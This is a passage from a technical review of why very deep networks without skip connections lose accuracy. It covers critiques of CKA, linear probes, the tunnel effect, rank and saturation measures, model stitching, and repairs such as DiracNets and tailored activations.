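Ding, Denain and Steinhardt made the first criticism in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each step they measured the distance between the reduced representation and the original, as well as the accuracy of a linear probe that classifies the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change as detectable once the distance exceeded the typical distance between two networks trained from different random starts.

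| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Orthogonal Procrustes is an older measure that rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and then adds up the remaining squared differences. CKA failed because small components hardly affect it, which is also why the four-image example is misleading. The result also holds for convolutional networks. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeats the test on 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, where CKA changed detectably only after about 99 per cent of the components were removed.

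This criticism matters for idle layers because a layer might add many small but useful features and still have a CKA near 1 with the layer before it. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a related case in which an image representation reduced to its 300 largest principal components still had a CKA of 0.972 with the original. But a score for how well two halves of the features agree about the images fell from 0.73 to −0.14. Part of that fall may come from the change of coordinates, since principal components are uncorrelated by construction and two sets of them have little reason to agree.

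CKA did better in another test by Ding and colleagues that was much closer to its use on plain networks. Using all the layers of five 14-layer ResNets, they tested whether layers that CKA placed further from the best one also differed more from it in probe accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.51 for probes on CIFAR-100 and 0.37 for probes on a dataset of house numbers, compared with 0.49 and 0.36 for Procrustes. These correlations are moderate, but CKA was no worse than Procrustes at distinguishing layers of different depths. When the networks differed only in their random initialization, neither measure could predict accuracy on corrupted images.

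The second criticism is about outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a representation and a copy of it in which one group of images has moved a distance c in some direction. They proved that as c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / s) · √d

Here ρ is the share of images in the smaller group, m is the mean activation vector of that group, s is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and d is the effective number of dimensions of the representation. If the smaller group is a single typical image out of 10,000 and d is 100, the limit is about 0.001, so moving that image's activation vector far enough makes two otherwise identical layers look unrelated.

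Such a move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the move, so it need not change what the network does. Davari and colleagues also showed that shifting a whole class of images parallel to the boundary that separates it from the rest lowers CKA, even though the same linear classifier still works with the same margin. They offer the theorem as an explanation of why a few dominant images can govern the block structure. In addition, they trained networks to have high or low CKA as they chose, while the networks' behaviour stayed nearly the same. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes this as setting the scores between several layers to values chosen in advance. It also notes that no similarity measure did best in every test it reviews.

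Ordinary training does not aim at a particular heatmap, yet it produced outliers in the form of the dominant images. This weakens the objection that these are constructed cases. Switching to a different kernel does not avoid the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried several, and all were sensitive to the dominant images, though the linear kernel gave the strongest blocks.

Model stitching is an alternative that compares what networks do instead of how they arrange images. It joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trainable connection and measures how well the hybrid performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class part of ImageNet, and finds CKA scores harder to interpret because they have no intuitive meaning in terms of performance. In a version of the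 test that uses images one of the networks cannot distinguish from the originals, CKA sometimes deviated significantly from the stitching result.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) proposes another replacement for CKA. Like CKA, the new score passes the layer-matching check of Kornblith and colleagues. Under perturbations like those Davari and colleagues studied, which keep the classes linearly separable, CKA kept falling as the perturbation grew, while the new score dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78.

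The probes are better evidence than the heatmap for the 66-layer plain network. They directly measure how well a linear classifier separates the classes at each layer, so a small but useful feature would raise their accuracy even if it left CKA near 1.

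## What can be read out of each layer

Linear probes on the 66-layer plain network stopped improving less than halfway through its layers, which could be due to either poor training or overfitting. Measuring the probes on training images as well as test images could distinguish the two, provided the probes are too small to fit the training images by themselves.

### Fitting a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method. For a trained network it works like this:

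1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run the training images through the network and record the activations h of one layer.
3. Set up a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are the probe's own weights and softmax turns one score per class into probabilities.
4. Adjust W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the true classes, leaving the network untouched.
5. Measure the probe's error on images held back from training.
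6. Repeat for every layer.

The fourth step is a convex problem, so the optimization can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Poor probe performance therefore reflects the layer's activations.

A layer can only rearrange or discard the information it receives about the image, yet probe accuracy usually improves with depth. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio found a probe error of 94 per cent after the first residual block and 31 per cent after the last. A probe measures how easily a linear classifier can identify the class from a layer's output, not how much information the output contains. A fall in probe accuracy from one layer to the next therefore does not prove that the network has permanently lost information.

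Layers with random weights also help a probe. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, probe error on test images fell from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers before the network was trained. Judging a trained layer fairly therefore requires comparing its probe score with the same layer's score before training.

Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs may itself overfit. The first layer of the plain networks of Kornblith and colleagues has 98,304 activations per image, so a probe for ten classes needs about 983,000 weights. Averaging each channel over all its positions leaves 96 numbers and 960 weights. Alain and Bengio used this averaging for the ResNet, and for another large network they kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per layer.

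If a layer has more activations than there are training images, and no image's activations are a linear combination of the others', a linear probe can give each training image any score. It can therefore reach 100 per cent accuracy on those images even in an untrained network. Probes on pooled activations avoid this problem, but they ignore where in the image a feature occurs.

In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020) averaged each channel in two versions of an 18-layer ResNet down to grids between 1 × 1 and 7 × 7 before fitting the probes. Smaller grids lowered probe accuracy, especially in the early layers. They chose 4 × 4 as a compromise, which leaves 3,072 numbers for a layer with 192 channels. Other groups pool each channel to one number, so probe curves from different papers are not directly comparable.

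### What each explanation predicts

If a deep network failed to train, its layers never learned to separate even the training images. The accuracy of pooled probes on those images should level off well below 100 per cent or fall with depth, and test accuracy should show the same pattern.

If the network overfitted, probe accuracy on the training images should reach about 100 per cent at some layer and stay there in later layers, while accuracy on test images levels off or falls.

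A loss of spatial detail could produce either pattern, but it should also shrink the difference between full and pooled probes, because pooling discards no information once every position holds the same values. A smaller difference is a weaker sign than the others, since a network that ends in global average pooling doesn't need to preserve much information about position in its last layers.

The network's training error gives one point on the training curve, the one for the last convolutional layer. These networks end in a linear classifier on pooled activations, so a pooled probe on that layer should fit the training images about as well as the network does. With a starting learning rate of 0.01, the 56-layer plain network of Li and colleagues had a training error of 0.70 per cent, so its last probe would reach about 99 per cent on the training images, which is the overfitting pattern.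 At a learning rate of 0.1, the training error was 6.49 per cent, and the last probe would probably reach only about 94 per cent.

None of the papers discussed here reports probe results on both training and held-out images for each layer. Alain and Bengio define the probe loss on training, validation and test images, but their layer-by-layer results for MNIST and the ResNet are errors on held-out images. Richter and colleagues give only test accuracy, and Kornblith and colleagues plot a single accuracy curve for each network. Adding the second curve would take almost no extra computation, because anyone who fits a probe already has the training activations.

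Probes can reveal a failure that does not show in the final error. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers, chosen because it would not train on MNIST. Adding one long skip connection around the first half made it trainable, and the loss then looked normal. But the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) comes closest to a study of both training and test error. It follows an 18-layer ResNet and a vision transformer for up to 4,000 epochs, long after they fit the training images. It measures both errors for the whole network and tracks individual layers with CKA and the decision regions of probes. Sharon and Dar distinguish a phase of general learning, a phase of memorising mislabelled or untypical images, and a phase of further change after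 the fit is perfect. When they trained the ResNet with Adam, its first layer in the last phase was more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the epoch with the best early-stopping result. They did not see this with SGD. So overfitting can come with changes in the first layer, and poor early layers do not prove that training failed.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Tunnel Effect* that a sufficiently large classifier splits into two parts. The first layers, called the extractor, produce activations from which a linear classifier can predict the class. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress those activations and add little accuracy.

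They trained fully connected networks, VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet images to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. To locate the boundary, they fitted a probe to every layer and took the first one to reach 95 per cent, or 98 per cent, of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Dataset | Boundary at 95% | Boundary at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
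| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The boundary is sharp in the plain VGG networks, but in the ResNet on CIFAR-10 it moves by nine layers when the threshold moves by three points. The definition also has a drawback for explaining why deep networks lose accuracy, because it is relative to the network's own final score. A badly trained network that ends at 60 per cent has a "tunnel" starting where its probes pass 57 per cent.

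Inside the tunnel of the 19-layer VGG network, images of the same class moved closer together and the class centres moved apart. Deeper networks did not have more layers that build features. Fully connected networks of different depths all entered the tunnel at the fourth layer, and VGG networks with 16 and 19 layers both entered it at the seventh.

Masarczyk and colleagues also removed the skip connections from ResNets with 18 and 34 layers, making them plain networks. Probe accuracy levelled off two layers earlier than in the ordinary ResNets. This is the tunnel result closest to the deep plain networks in dispute, although 34 layers is only about half the depth of the 66-layer network.

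The tunnel lowers accuracy on unfamiliar data. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted probes to sort images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there on. The fall was steeper in the ResNets without skip connections. It was mildest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The tunnel layers seem to discard information that the trained classes do not require, even when it is needed to recognize other classes.

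In VGG networks, the tunnel begins about where the receptive-field rule of Richter and colleagues predicts. For the 19-layer network on 32-pixel images, the rule puts the border layer at the eighth convolution, and the probes of Masarczyk and colleagues reach 95 per cent of final accuracy one layer earlier. But receptive fields cannot be the only cause of tunnels, because fully connected networks have them too, even though their first-layer neurons already receive the whole image.

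### Larger images and more classes

All of these experiments used 32-pixel images and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 64 networks and 8,604 probes to test how general the effect is. They trained VGG networks, ResNets and vision transformers, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes at several image sizes.

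They measured the tunnel's effect on accuracy for an unfamiliar dataset by dividing the probe accuracy at the last layer before the output by the best probe accuracy at any layer. A score of 100 per cent means no tunnel. Across eight unfamiliar datasets, 39 of the 64 networks had an average score below 80 per cent, and only four averaged 95 or more. Every network trained on CIFAR images had a tunnel.

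Several results bear on depth:

- **Depth.** A VGG network with 11 layers kept 89.2 per cent of its best accuracy on unfamiliar data, and one with 17 layers kept 69.4 per cent.
- **Image size.** In a 17-layer VGG network, accuracy on unfamiliar data began to fall at layer 9 with 32-pixel images and at layer 13 with 224-pixel images.
- **Early pooling.** Leaving out the first two pooling steps raised the score of VGG networks on 32-pixel images from 64.9 to 84.4 per cent. It removed the tunnel from the 11-layer version altogether.
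- **Classes and images.** With the number of images fixed at 10,000, more classes meant a weaker tunnel. With 100 classes, raising the number of images per class from 100 to 700 made relatively little difference.

The effects of image size and early pooling fit the receptive-field explanation. The last result is harder to reconcile with the idea that layers go unused because the network has too much capacity for its data. If that were the cause, a network trained on seven times as much data should have used many more layers. In a joint analysis of all the variables, Harun and colleagues likewise found that the number of weights per image played a minor role.

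They proposed that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training images, and that with enough diversity the tunnel disappears. Of eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet dataset, only the two 50-layer ResNets showed even a weak tunnel.

The two groups disagree about whether tunnel layers learn anything specific to a task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a 19-layer VGG network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving its layers after each task. Replacing the first task's tunnel with the second's left first-task accuracy at 92 per cent. Harun and colleagues did the same with an 18-layer ResNet and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell from 64.0 to 37.6 per cent on 32-pixel images. The experiments used different architectures, numbers of classes and images, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

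### Idle layers and test accuracy

A tunnel does not necessarily lower test accuracy. Its layers mostly remove differences between images of the same class, which are not needed to identify the class. Probes on the trained classes do not get worse inside the tunnel.

When Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of the 19-layer VGG network from scratch, accuracy stayed similar until the network became shorter than the original extractor. So the extra layers were unnecessary, and they did not noticeably reduce accuracy. However, resetting the tunnel layers of a trained network to their initial weights made accuracy considerably worse, presumably because these layers have to pass the signal on in a form the classifier can use.

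Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, turned this into a training method. After every epoch they compute, for each layer,

spread within classes / spread between classes

on 5 per cent of the training images. If a layer's ratio has risen since the first epoch, they count the layer as building features. If it has fallen, they count it as compressing them. Once no label has changed for 15 epochs, they cut off the compressing layers, attach a single linear layer in their place and continue training.

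Shortening the networks removed between 35.2 and 94.2 per cent of their weights across 21 combinations of network and dataset. The shortened networks had a slightly better average rank than the full ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Depth mattered more than the number of weights, since cutting too early hurt performance even when the wide activations there gave the new classifier more weights than a later cut would have.

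Idle layers sometimes reduce accuracy, as the border-layer experiments suggested. In a 2020 study, Richter and colleagues removed the unproductive layers from a 19-layer VGG network and retrained it on CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy rose from 86.6 to 89.4 per cent with about an eighth of the weights. Training lasted only 30 epochs, so the full network may have needed more time.

Idle layers alone are therefore not evidence of a fault. A more important sign is probes that level off at a lower accuracy than those of a shallower network.

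### Effective rank

Masarczyk and colleagues also tracked the rank of each layer's representation, which is the number of independent directions along which its activations vary. In practice, tiny random variation makes nearly every direction count toward the rank, so researchers use an effective rank, which ignores directions with very little variance.

The number of directions counted depends on the chosen cut-off. Suppose the variances along five directions are 100, 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.05. Masarczyk and colleagues count every direction whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest, which gives four. Counting the directions needed to explain 99 per cent of the total variance gives three.

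In the 19-layer VGG network, the effective rank fell across the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. A good classifier might do this by mapping all the images of a class to nearly the same point, a tendency researchers call neural collapse. Ten classes then leave ten points, which span at most nine directions once the mean is subtracted. In the ResNets, the rank stayed higher.

Rank can also fall because a signal decays on its way through the layers, before the network has learned anything. Imagine that each layer stretches one direction by 5 per cent and shrinks another by 5 per cent, and that these directions line up from layer to layer. The ratio of their variances after L layers is

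(1.05 / 0.95)^(2L)

which passes 1,000 at 35 layers. By the rule of Masarczyk and colleagues, the weaker direction then no longer counts. If it carried the difference between cats and dogs, later layers would have to recover that difference from a very faint signal.

A layer can have a low rank because it has compressed what it learned, or because it has lost or never found the distinctions between classes. The two cases look the same in a plot of rank against depth, but they differ in probe accuracy. For example, a layer with a rank of ten might have a probe accuracy of 94 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

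In the VGG network, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 updates and stayed low for the rest of training, so the compression cannot be a final step that follows learning. Masarczyk and colleagues do not explain why the early fall in rank is followed by good features.

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning use rank in the same way. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that deeper networks had a lower effective rank, more inactive units and worse results.

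### Layer saturation

Saturation is effective rank as a share of the layer's width. Richter and colleagues define it as

saturation = directions needed for 99% of the variance / number of channels

and treat every position in a convolutional layer as a separate observation. A layer with 512 channels that needs 26 directions has a saturation of 5 per cent. The calculation needs only running sums during training, whereas probes require a separate classifier for every layer.

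A "tail" is a run of at least three consecutive layers whose average saturation is at least 50 per cent below that of the rest of the network. In plain networks, probe accuracy typically stays about the same throughout the tail, so these layers pass the solution along without improving it. In ResNets, probe accuracy rises and falls from layer to layer because the signal can skip a block.

Saturation ignores small directions, much as CKA does, but these can matter a great deal even in a layer with low saturation. To test this, Richter and colleagues projected the outputs of all layers onto their main directions and measured test accuracy again. In 40 VGG networks with 19 layers, keeping 99.95 per cent of the variance made no detectable difference, although that took only 1,841 of 5,860 directions. But keeping 99 per cent, the share that saturation uses, lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points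 on average.

Saturation can be used to find idle layers, but not to tell whether the network overfits. In *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training*, Richter, Malihi and colleagues (2021) trained small fully connected networks until the validation loss began to rise, a sign of overfitting. Saturation flattened out and showed no drastic change at that point.

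The absolute level of saturation is also hard to interpret, because it rises with harder tasks and narrower layers. The position of the tail is more stable. When Richter and colleagues reduced the width of VGG networks to an eighth, probes still improved only minimally beyond the point that the receptive field predicts. Because these narrow networks were short of capacity, this is good evidence that excess capacity does not cause the idle layers in VGG networks on small images.

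### Model stitching

Probes judge an early layer by how well a linear classifier does on its output, which is a harsh test for a layer whose job is to supply later layers with edges and textures. Model stitching instead feeds that output into the later layers of a trained network. The method dates from 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it into a general measure in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*.

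Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze both. Replace the first ℓ layers of A with those of B, and call the small trainable layer that joins the parts s. For convolutional networks, s is a 1 × 1 convolution with batch normalisation on either side, so it can remix channels but not move anything between positions. Train only s, then compute

stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of A

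If A has an error of 6 per cent and the stitched network has an error of 8 per cent, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A penalty of zero or less means that replacing A's early layers with B's did not increase the error. To check that s alone could not explain a low penalty, Bansal and colleagues stitched in layers from an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

Unlike CKA, the penalty depends on which network supplies the early layers. Early layers from a ResNet trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images improved a network trained on 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but layers from the narrow network did not improve the wide one. CKA could have shown only that the networks differed. Stitching also ignores activations that the later layers do not need, since s can drop them.

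Each comparison with this method requires training, the result depends on the task, and joining different architectures requires choosing s carefully. A penalty on test images also does not show why one set of layers is worse, so one would still need to measure the stitched network's error on the training images.

Bansal and colleagues varied the width, the data and the training time, but did not compare networks of different depths. The plain networks of Kornblith and colleagues would suit that comparison, because they all have the same widths and grid sizes. One could stitch the first layers of the 66-layer network to the last layers of the 18-layer one. A clear penalty would mean that the extra depth had damaged the early layers, and a penalty near zero would suggest that the damage was in the later ones.

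A related result suggests what overfitting would look like in that test. Bansal and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the labels replaced by random ones, and stitched their early layers into a network trained on correct labels. With up to half the labels random, the first half of the layers was as good as the normal network's, so memorising wrong labels had mostly affected the second half. If plain networks behave the same way, a 66-layer network with poor layers in its first half is more likely to have trained badly than to have overfitted. Sharon and Dar's finding about the first layer under Adam is evidence against this, and neither group tested a deep plain network.

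## Making deep plain networks train without removing layers

Researchers can also look for the cause of the accuracy loss by changing a deep plain network's starting weights, activation function or training while keeping its depth and number of weights the same. If accuracy recovers, the number of weights did not cause the loss. If the changed network fits its training images but still does worse on new ones than it should, poor training was not the only cause.

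A successful repair is stronger evidence of what caused the accuracy loss when its effect is specific. Stochastic depth, for example, improves ResNets, but this could be because it makes them easier to optimize or because it regularizes them. A repair is most informative when researchers change one thing, report both training and test error, and try several depths. Few studies do all of this.

### An identity kernel inside every layer

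Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2017), in *DiracNets*, built the identity into the weights of a plain network. In place of an ordinary kernel W, each layer uses

kernel = a · I + b · W / ‖W‖

where I is the identity kernel and a and b are learned numbers, one of each per channel. Training starts with a = 1 and b = 0.1, so each layer at first does little more than copy its input. This is close to the starting point that He and colleagues had in mind when they argued that a deeper network can always match a shallower one.

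The change does not affect what the network can compute. If training sets a to zero, the layer is an ordinary convolution. After training, one can add the two parts into a single kernel, so the finished network is a plain chain of convolutions and ReLUs.

On CIFAR-10, plain networks and DiracNets were equally accurate at 10 and 16 layers. The plain networks' accuracy then fell to 91.2 per cent at 34 layers and 88 per cent at 52. At 100 layers it was only about 40 per cent on both training and validation images, a clear case of degradation. The DiracNets scored 92.8 per cent at 34 layers and 92.4 per cent at 100. Both kinds of network have almost the same number of weights at each depth, so excess weights cannot explain the collapse of the 100-layer plain network.

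DiracNets were still less accurate than ResNets on CIFAR-10. A DiracNet with 28 layers, ten times the standard width and 36.5 million weights reached 95.25 per cent accuracy, while a ResNet of the same size reached 96.0 per cent. Zagoruyko and Komodakis suspected that the DiracNet was too weakly regularised, because they had not applied weight decay to a and b. The gap was smaller on ImageNet, where overfitting is less of a danger and the two designs had very similar training curves.

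### Three simple techniques together

Oyedotun, Shabayek and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Training of Very Deep Neural Networks without Skip Connections*, traced the failure of deep plain networks to two problems that occur together. Activations shrink towards zero or grow extremely large, and the units in a layer come to respond to every image in nearly the same way. They measured the second problem by the condition number of a layer's activation matrix, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. When this ratio is very large, small differences between similar images can change the weights drastically.

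They trained fully connected 100-layer networks, with 300 units per layer, on USPS, a set of 7,291 small images of handwritten digits. Each network had roughly nine million weights, over a thousand per image. Without normalisation, the activations had mostly decayed after about 20 layers. With batch normalisation, some activations reached a million.

The repair combines batch normalisation, a leaky ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by 0.3, and a cap on the length of each unit's weight vector. All three turned out to be necessary:

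| Techniques used | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation and leaky ReLU | 78.38% | 79.52% |
| Batch normalisation and weight cap | 82.90% | 81.86% |
| Leaky ReLU and weight cap | 83.62% | 82.11% |
| All three | 0.11% | 5.48% |

Guessing would give about 90 per cent error. A network this large that cannot fit a few thousand digits is failing to train, and the repaired version has just as many weights. But these networks have no convolutions, so the experiment does not test the loss of spatial detail. Oyedotun and colleagues also did not compare them with a matching ResNet.

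For their convolutional test, Oyedotun and colleagues trained a 50-layer plain network with 0.72 million weights on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. Its test error was 6.65 per cent, compared with 6.97 per cent for the 56-layer ResNet of 2015 and about 15 per cent for the plain version of that ResNet. The result is not clear-cut, because only 18 of the convolutions have 3 × 3 kernels. The others are 1 × 1 and do not mix positions, so the network blurs the image far less than a 50-layer network of 3 × 3 kernels would. It also trained for more than twice as long as the 2015 networks. Oyedotun and colleagues list no training error for it and tried only one depth.

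They criticised earlier repairs that restored only the training error. By their reading, the plain networks that Xiao and colleagues trained with orthogonal kernels fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, but had a test error of 18 per cent with 32 layers and about 24 per cent with 128. Networks with 10 layers and a tenth of the weights had long since reached test errors below 10 per cent.

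### Changing the activation function

Activation shaping addresses the problem that many ReLU layers map all images to similar outputs. Applying the one-layer formula repeatedly gives a map C from the cosine similarity c of two inputs to that of their outputs. In a deep ReLU network, this map is almost flat.

Martens and colleagues call their method Deep Kernel Shaping. It replaces the activation function φ(x) with

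γ · (φ(αx + β) + δ)

and chooses the four constants, before training, so that the map for the whole network has C(0) = 0 and a slope of 1.5 at c = 1. Two more conditions keep the size of the activations steady. The slopes of the layers multiply, so in a simple chain of 100 layers each layer has a slope of only about 1.004 and is very nearly linear. The constants could be absorbed into the weights and biases, which means that the network can compute the same functions as before.

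Martens and colleagues removed the skip connections and batch normalisation from a 101-layer ResNet and trained it on ImageNet with K-FAC. With shaped softplus or tanh activations, it trained as fast as the standard ResNet. Both K-FAC and shaping were needed, since unshaped networks trained with K-FAC were slower or fitted the images less well, and shaped networks trained with SGD fell behind the ResNet. A 250-layer network on CIFAR-10 gave similar results.

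Shaping restored training more completely than test accuracy. The shaped networks overfitted more than ResNets and scored a few percentage points lower on the ImageNet test images. Martens and colleagues suggest that the cause might be the loss of noise from batch normalisation or a subtle change in what the network tends to learn. Their set-up may also have contributed, since they tuned the learning rates for training speed and used no weight decay. When they put skip connections back into the shaped networks, training with K-FAC was no faster and test accuracy barely improved, except with ReLU. The skip connections helped a great deal with SGD.

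Shaping works poorly with ReLU because scaling the input of a ReLU only scales its output, so one of the four constants is redundant. The method of Zhang, Botev and Martens, Tailored Activation Transformation, therefore uses a leaky ReLU and treats its negative slope α as the constant to choose. One layer changes the similarity c to

c + (1 − α)² / (π(1 + α²)) · [√(1 − c²) − c · arccos c]

This is the formula for an ordinary ReLU when α = 0. They pick α so that two unrelated images, which start at c = 0, leave the last layer with a similarity of 0.9 or 0.95. For a plain chain of 100 layers and a target of 0.9, α is about 0.57. One layer then raises the similarity from 0 to 0.04, compared with 0.32 for a ReLU.

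The top-1 accuracies on ImageNet, for plain networks without any normalisation and for standard ResNets with the same depth and width, were:

| Optimiser | Epochs | Plain, 50 layers | ResNet, 50 layers | Plain, 101 layers | ResNet, 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | 90 | 74.6% | 76.4% | 74.2% | 77.8% |
| K-FAC | 180 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 75.9% | 77.6% |
| SGD | 90 | 71.0% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 77.9% |
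| SGD | 180 | 72.3% | 76.6% | 73.8% | 77.6% |

Doubling the training time raised the plain networks' accuracy by 1.3 to 3.8 points and changed the ResNets' accuracy by at most 0.3 points. So even the repaired plain networks train slowly, which accounts for much of their remaining accuracy gap. At 50 layers, SGD eventually caught up with K-FAC, but it needed just over twice as many epochs.

In an appendix, Zhang, Botev and Martens compared the training accuracy of their networks with that of ordinary ReLU networks, also trained with K-FAC. The ReLU networks fitted the training images about as well or better, but their validation accuracy was 2.0 points lower at 50 layers and 2.4 points lower at 101. Degradation therefore cannot explain the difference, and neither can the number of weights, since the two kinds of network had the same depth, width and number of weights. Early blurring of the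 image is an unlikely cause because both kinds started without spatial averaging. The remaining explanation is that the activation function affects which solution training finds, much as depth does in the solvable kernel model.

The 101-layer network therefore has at least two problems of very different size. With an ordinary ReLU, switching from SGD to K-FAC raised its accuracy by about 30 points, presumably by making the network fit its training images. Tailoring the activation function then added only 2.4 points.

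### Whether extra depth helps after the repair

On ImageNet, He and colleagues' ordinary plain network did worse with 34 layers than with 18. Plain networks modified to fix this problem keep improving beyond that point, though how far depends on the modification.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Residual Learning*, argue that ReLUs gradually discard the input until the deep layers receive only noise. To prevent this, they train a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on random numbers. They then freeze it and place a copy in every block of the same width, beside the weights that learn from images. On CIFAR-10 this lowered the test error of a 110-layer plain network from 36.80 to 6.37 per cent, against 6.61 per cent for the 110-layer ResNet. The repaired network also has only about half as many weights as the original, but this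 reduction is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the ResNet has the full 1.7 million weights and does nearly as well.

The table gives top-1 errors on ImageNet for pairs of networks that differ in depth:

| Repair | Layers | Repaired plain network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity kernel | 18 → 34 | 30.37% → 27.79% | 29.62% → 27.17% |
| Frozen autoencoder | 18 → 34 | 29.9% → 27.5% | 30.2% → 26.7% |
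| Frozen autoencoder | 50 → 101 | 24.2% → 22.8% | 23.9% → 22.7% |
| Tailored leaky ReLU, SGD | 50 → 101 | 24.0% → 23.5% | 23.3% → 22.1% |

With either repair, going from 18 to 34 layers raises a plain network's accuracy by more than two points instead of lowering it. From 50 to 101 layers, the evidence is mixed. The plain networks with a frozen autoencoder gained as much as ResNets, but Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained them with a newer recipe and compared them with the original ResNet results. The tailored networks gained half a point when trained with SGD for 360 epochs, less than half of what the ResNets gained in 90 epochs, and gained nothing when trained with K-FAC.

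On CIFAR-10, adding layers stops improving accuracy at a much shallower depth. DiracNets were slightly less accurate with 100 layers than with 34. Networks with tailored activations kept roughly the same accuracy from 100 to 304 layers, while the accuracy of ordinary ReLU networks fell sharply. At these depths, the methods only prevent a loss of accuracy. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also saw little or no benefit beyond a certain depth in ResNets, and thought that the deeper layers of both DiracNets and ResNets used their weights poorly.

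Widening the tailored networks improved accuracy more than deepening them. Going from 50 to 101 layers raised accuracy from 76.0 to 76.5 per cent, while doubling the width raised it to 77.3 per cent at 50 layers and 77.6 per cent at 101 layers.

### Networks without skip connections in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on removing skip connections has mostly focused on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Their layers alternate between self-attention, which lets each position in the input use information from all the others, and small fully connected networks. Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) report in *Always Skip Attention* that self-attention fails catastrophically without a skip connection, while the other parts of a vision transformer, and older convolutional networks, still perform fairly well without one.

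*Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) had already applied kernel shaping to transformers. Without it, the training loss of a transformer with no skip connections got stuck at about 7.5. Kernel shaping allowed the network to train, but it needed about five times as many steps to match an ordinary transformer. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025) instead recovered the benefits of skip connections through the choice of starting weights, though that method works less well beyond 12 layers.

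Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained 24-layer transformers without skip connections. They used much the same methods that worked for plain convolutional networks, orthogonal starting weights and an optimiser that takes account of curvature, and also adjusted the sharpness of attention layer by layer. Averaged over eight language tests, accuracy was 43.5 per cent without skip connections and 45.2 per cent with them, under the same optimiser. A small loss therefore remains, as it does in plain convolutional networks, but the experiment does not show whether it comes from poorer fitting or poorer generalisation. With AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, the networks without skip connections became harder to train as they got deeper.

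### Hidden skip connections

Oyedotun and colleagues object that a DiracNet is not really a plain network, because its skip connections are "tucked into the weight tensors". Zagoruyko and Komodakis largely concede the point. Leaving out the scaling factors, and writing σ for batch normalisation followed by a ReLU, a DiracNet layer computes

y = σ(x + W ∗ x)

and a residual layer computes

y = x + σ(W ∗ x)

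where ∗ is convolution. The only difference is that in a DiracNet the non-linearity also acts on the signal that the identity carries forward.

The same objection applies to the tailored leaky ReLU, which is the sum of αx and (1 − α) · max(0, x). The first part lets the signal bypass the non-linearity, though not the weights. Zhang, Botev and Martens proved that such a network starts out with exactly the same similarity map as a ResNet without normalisation whose skip connections have the weight

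√(2α / (1 + α²))

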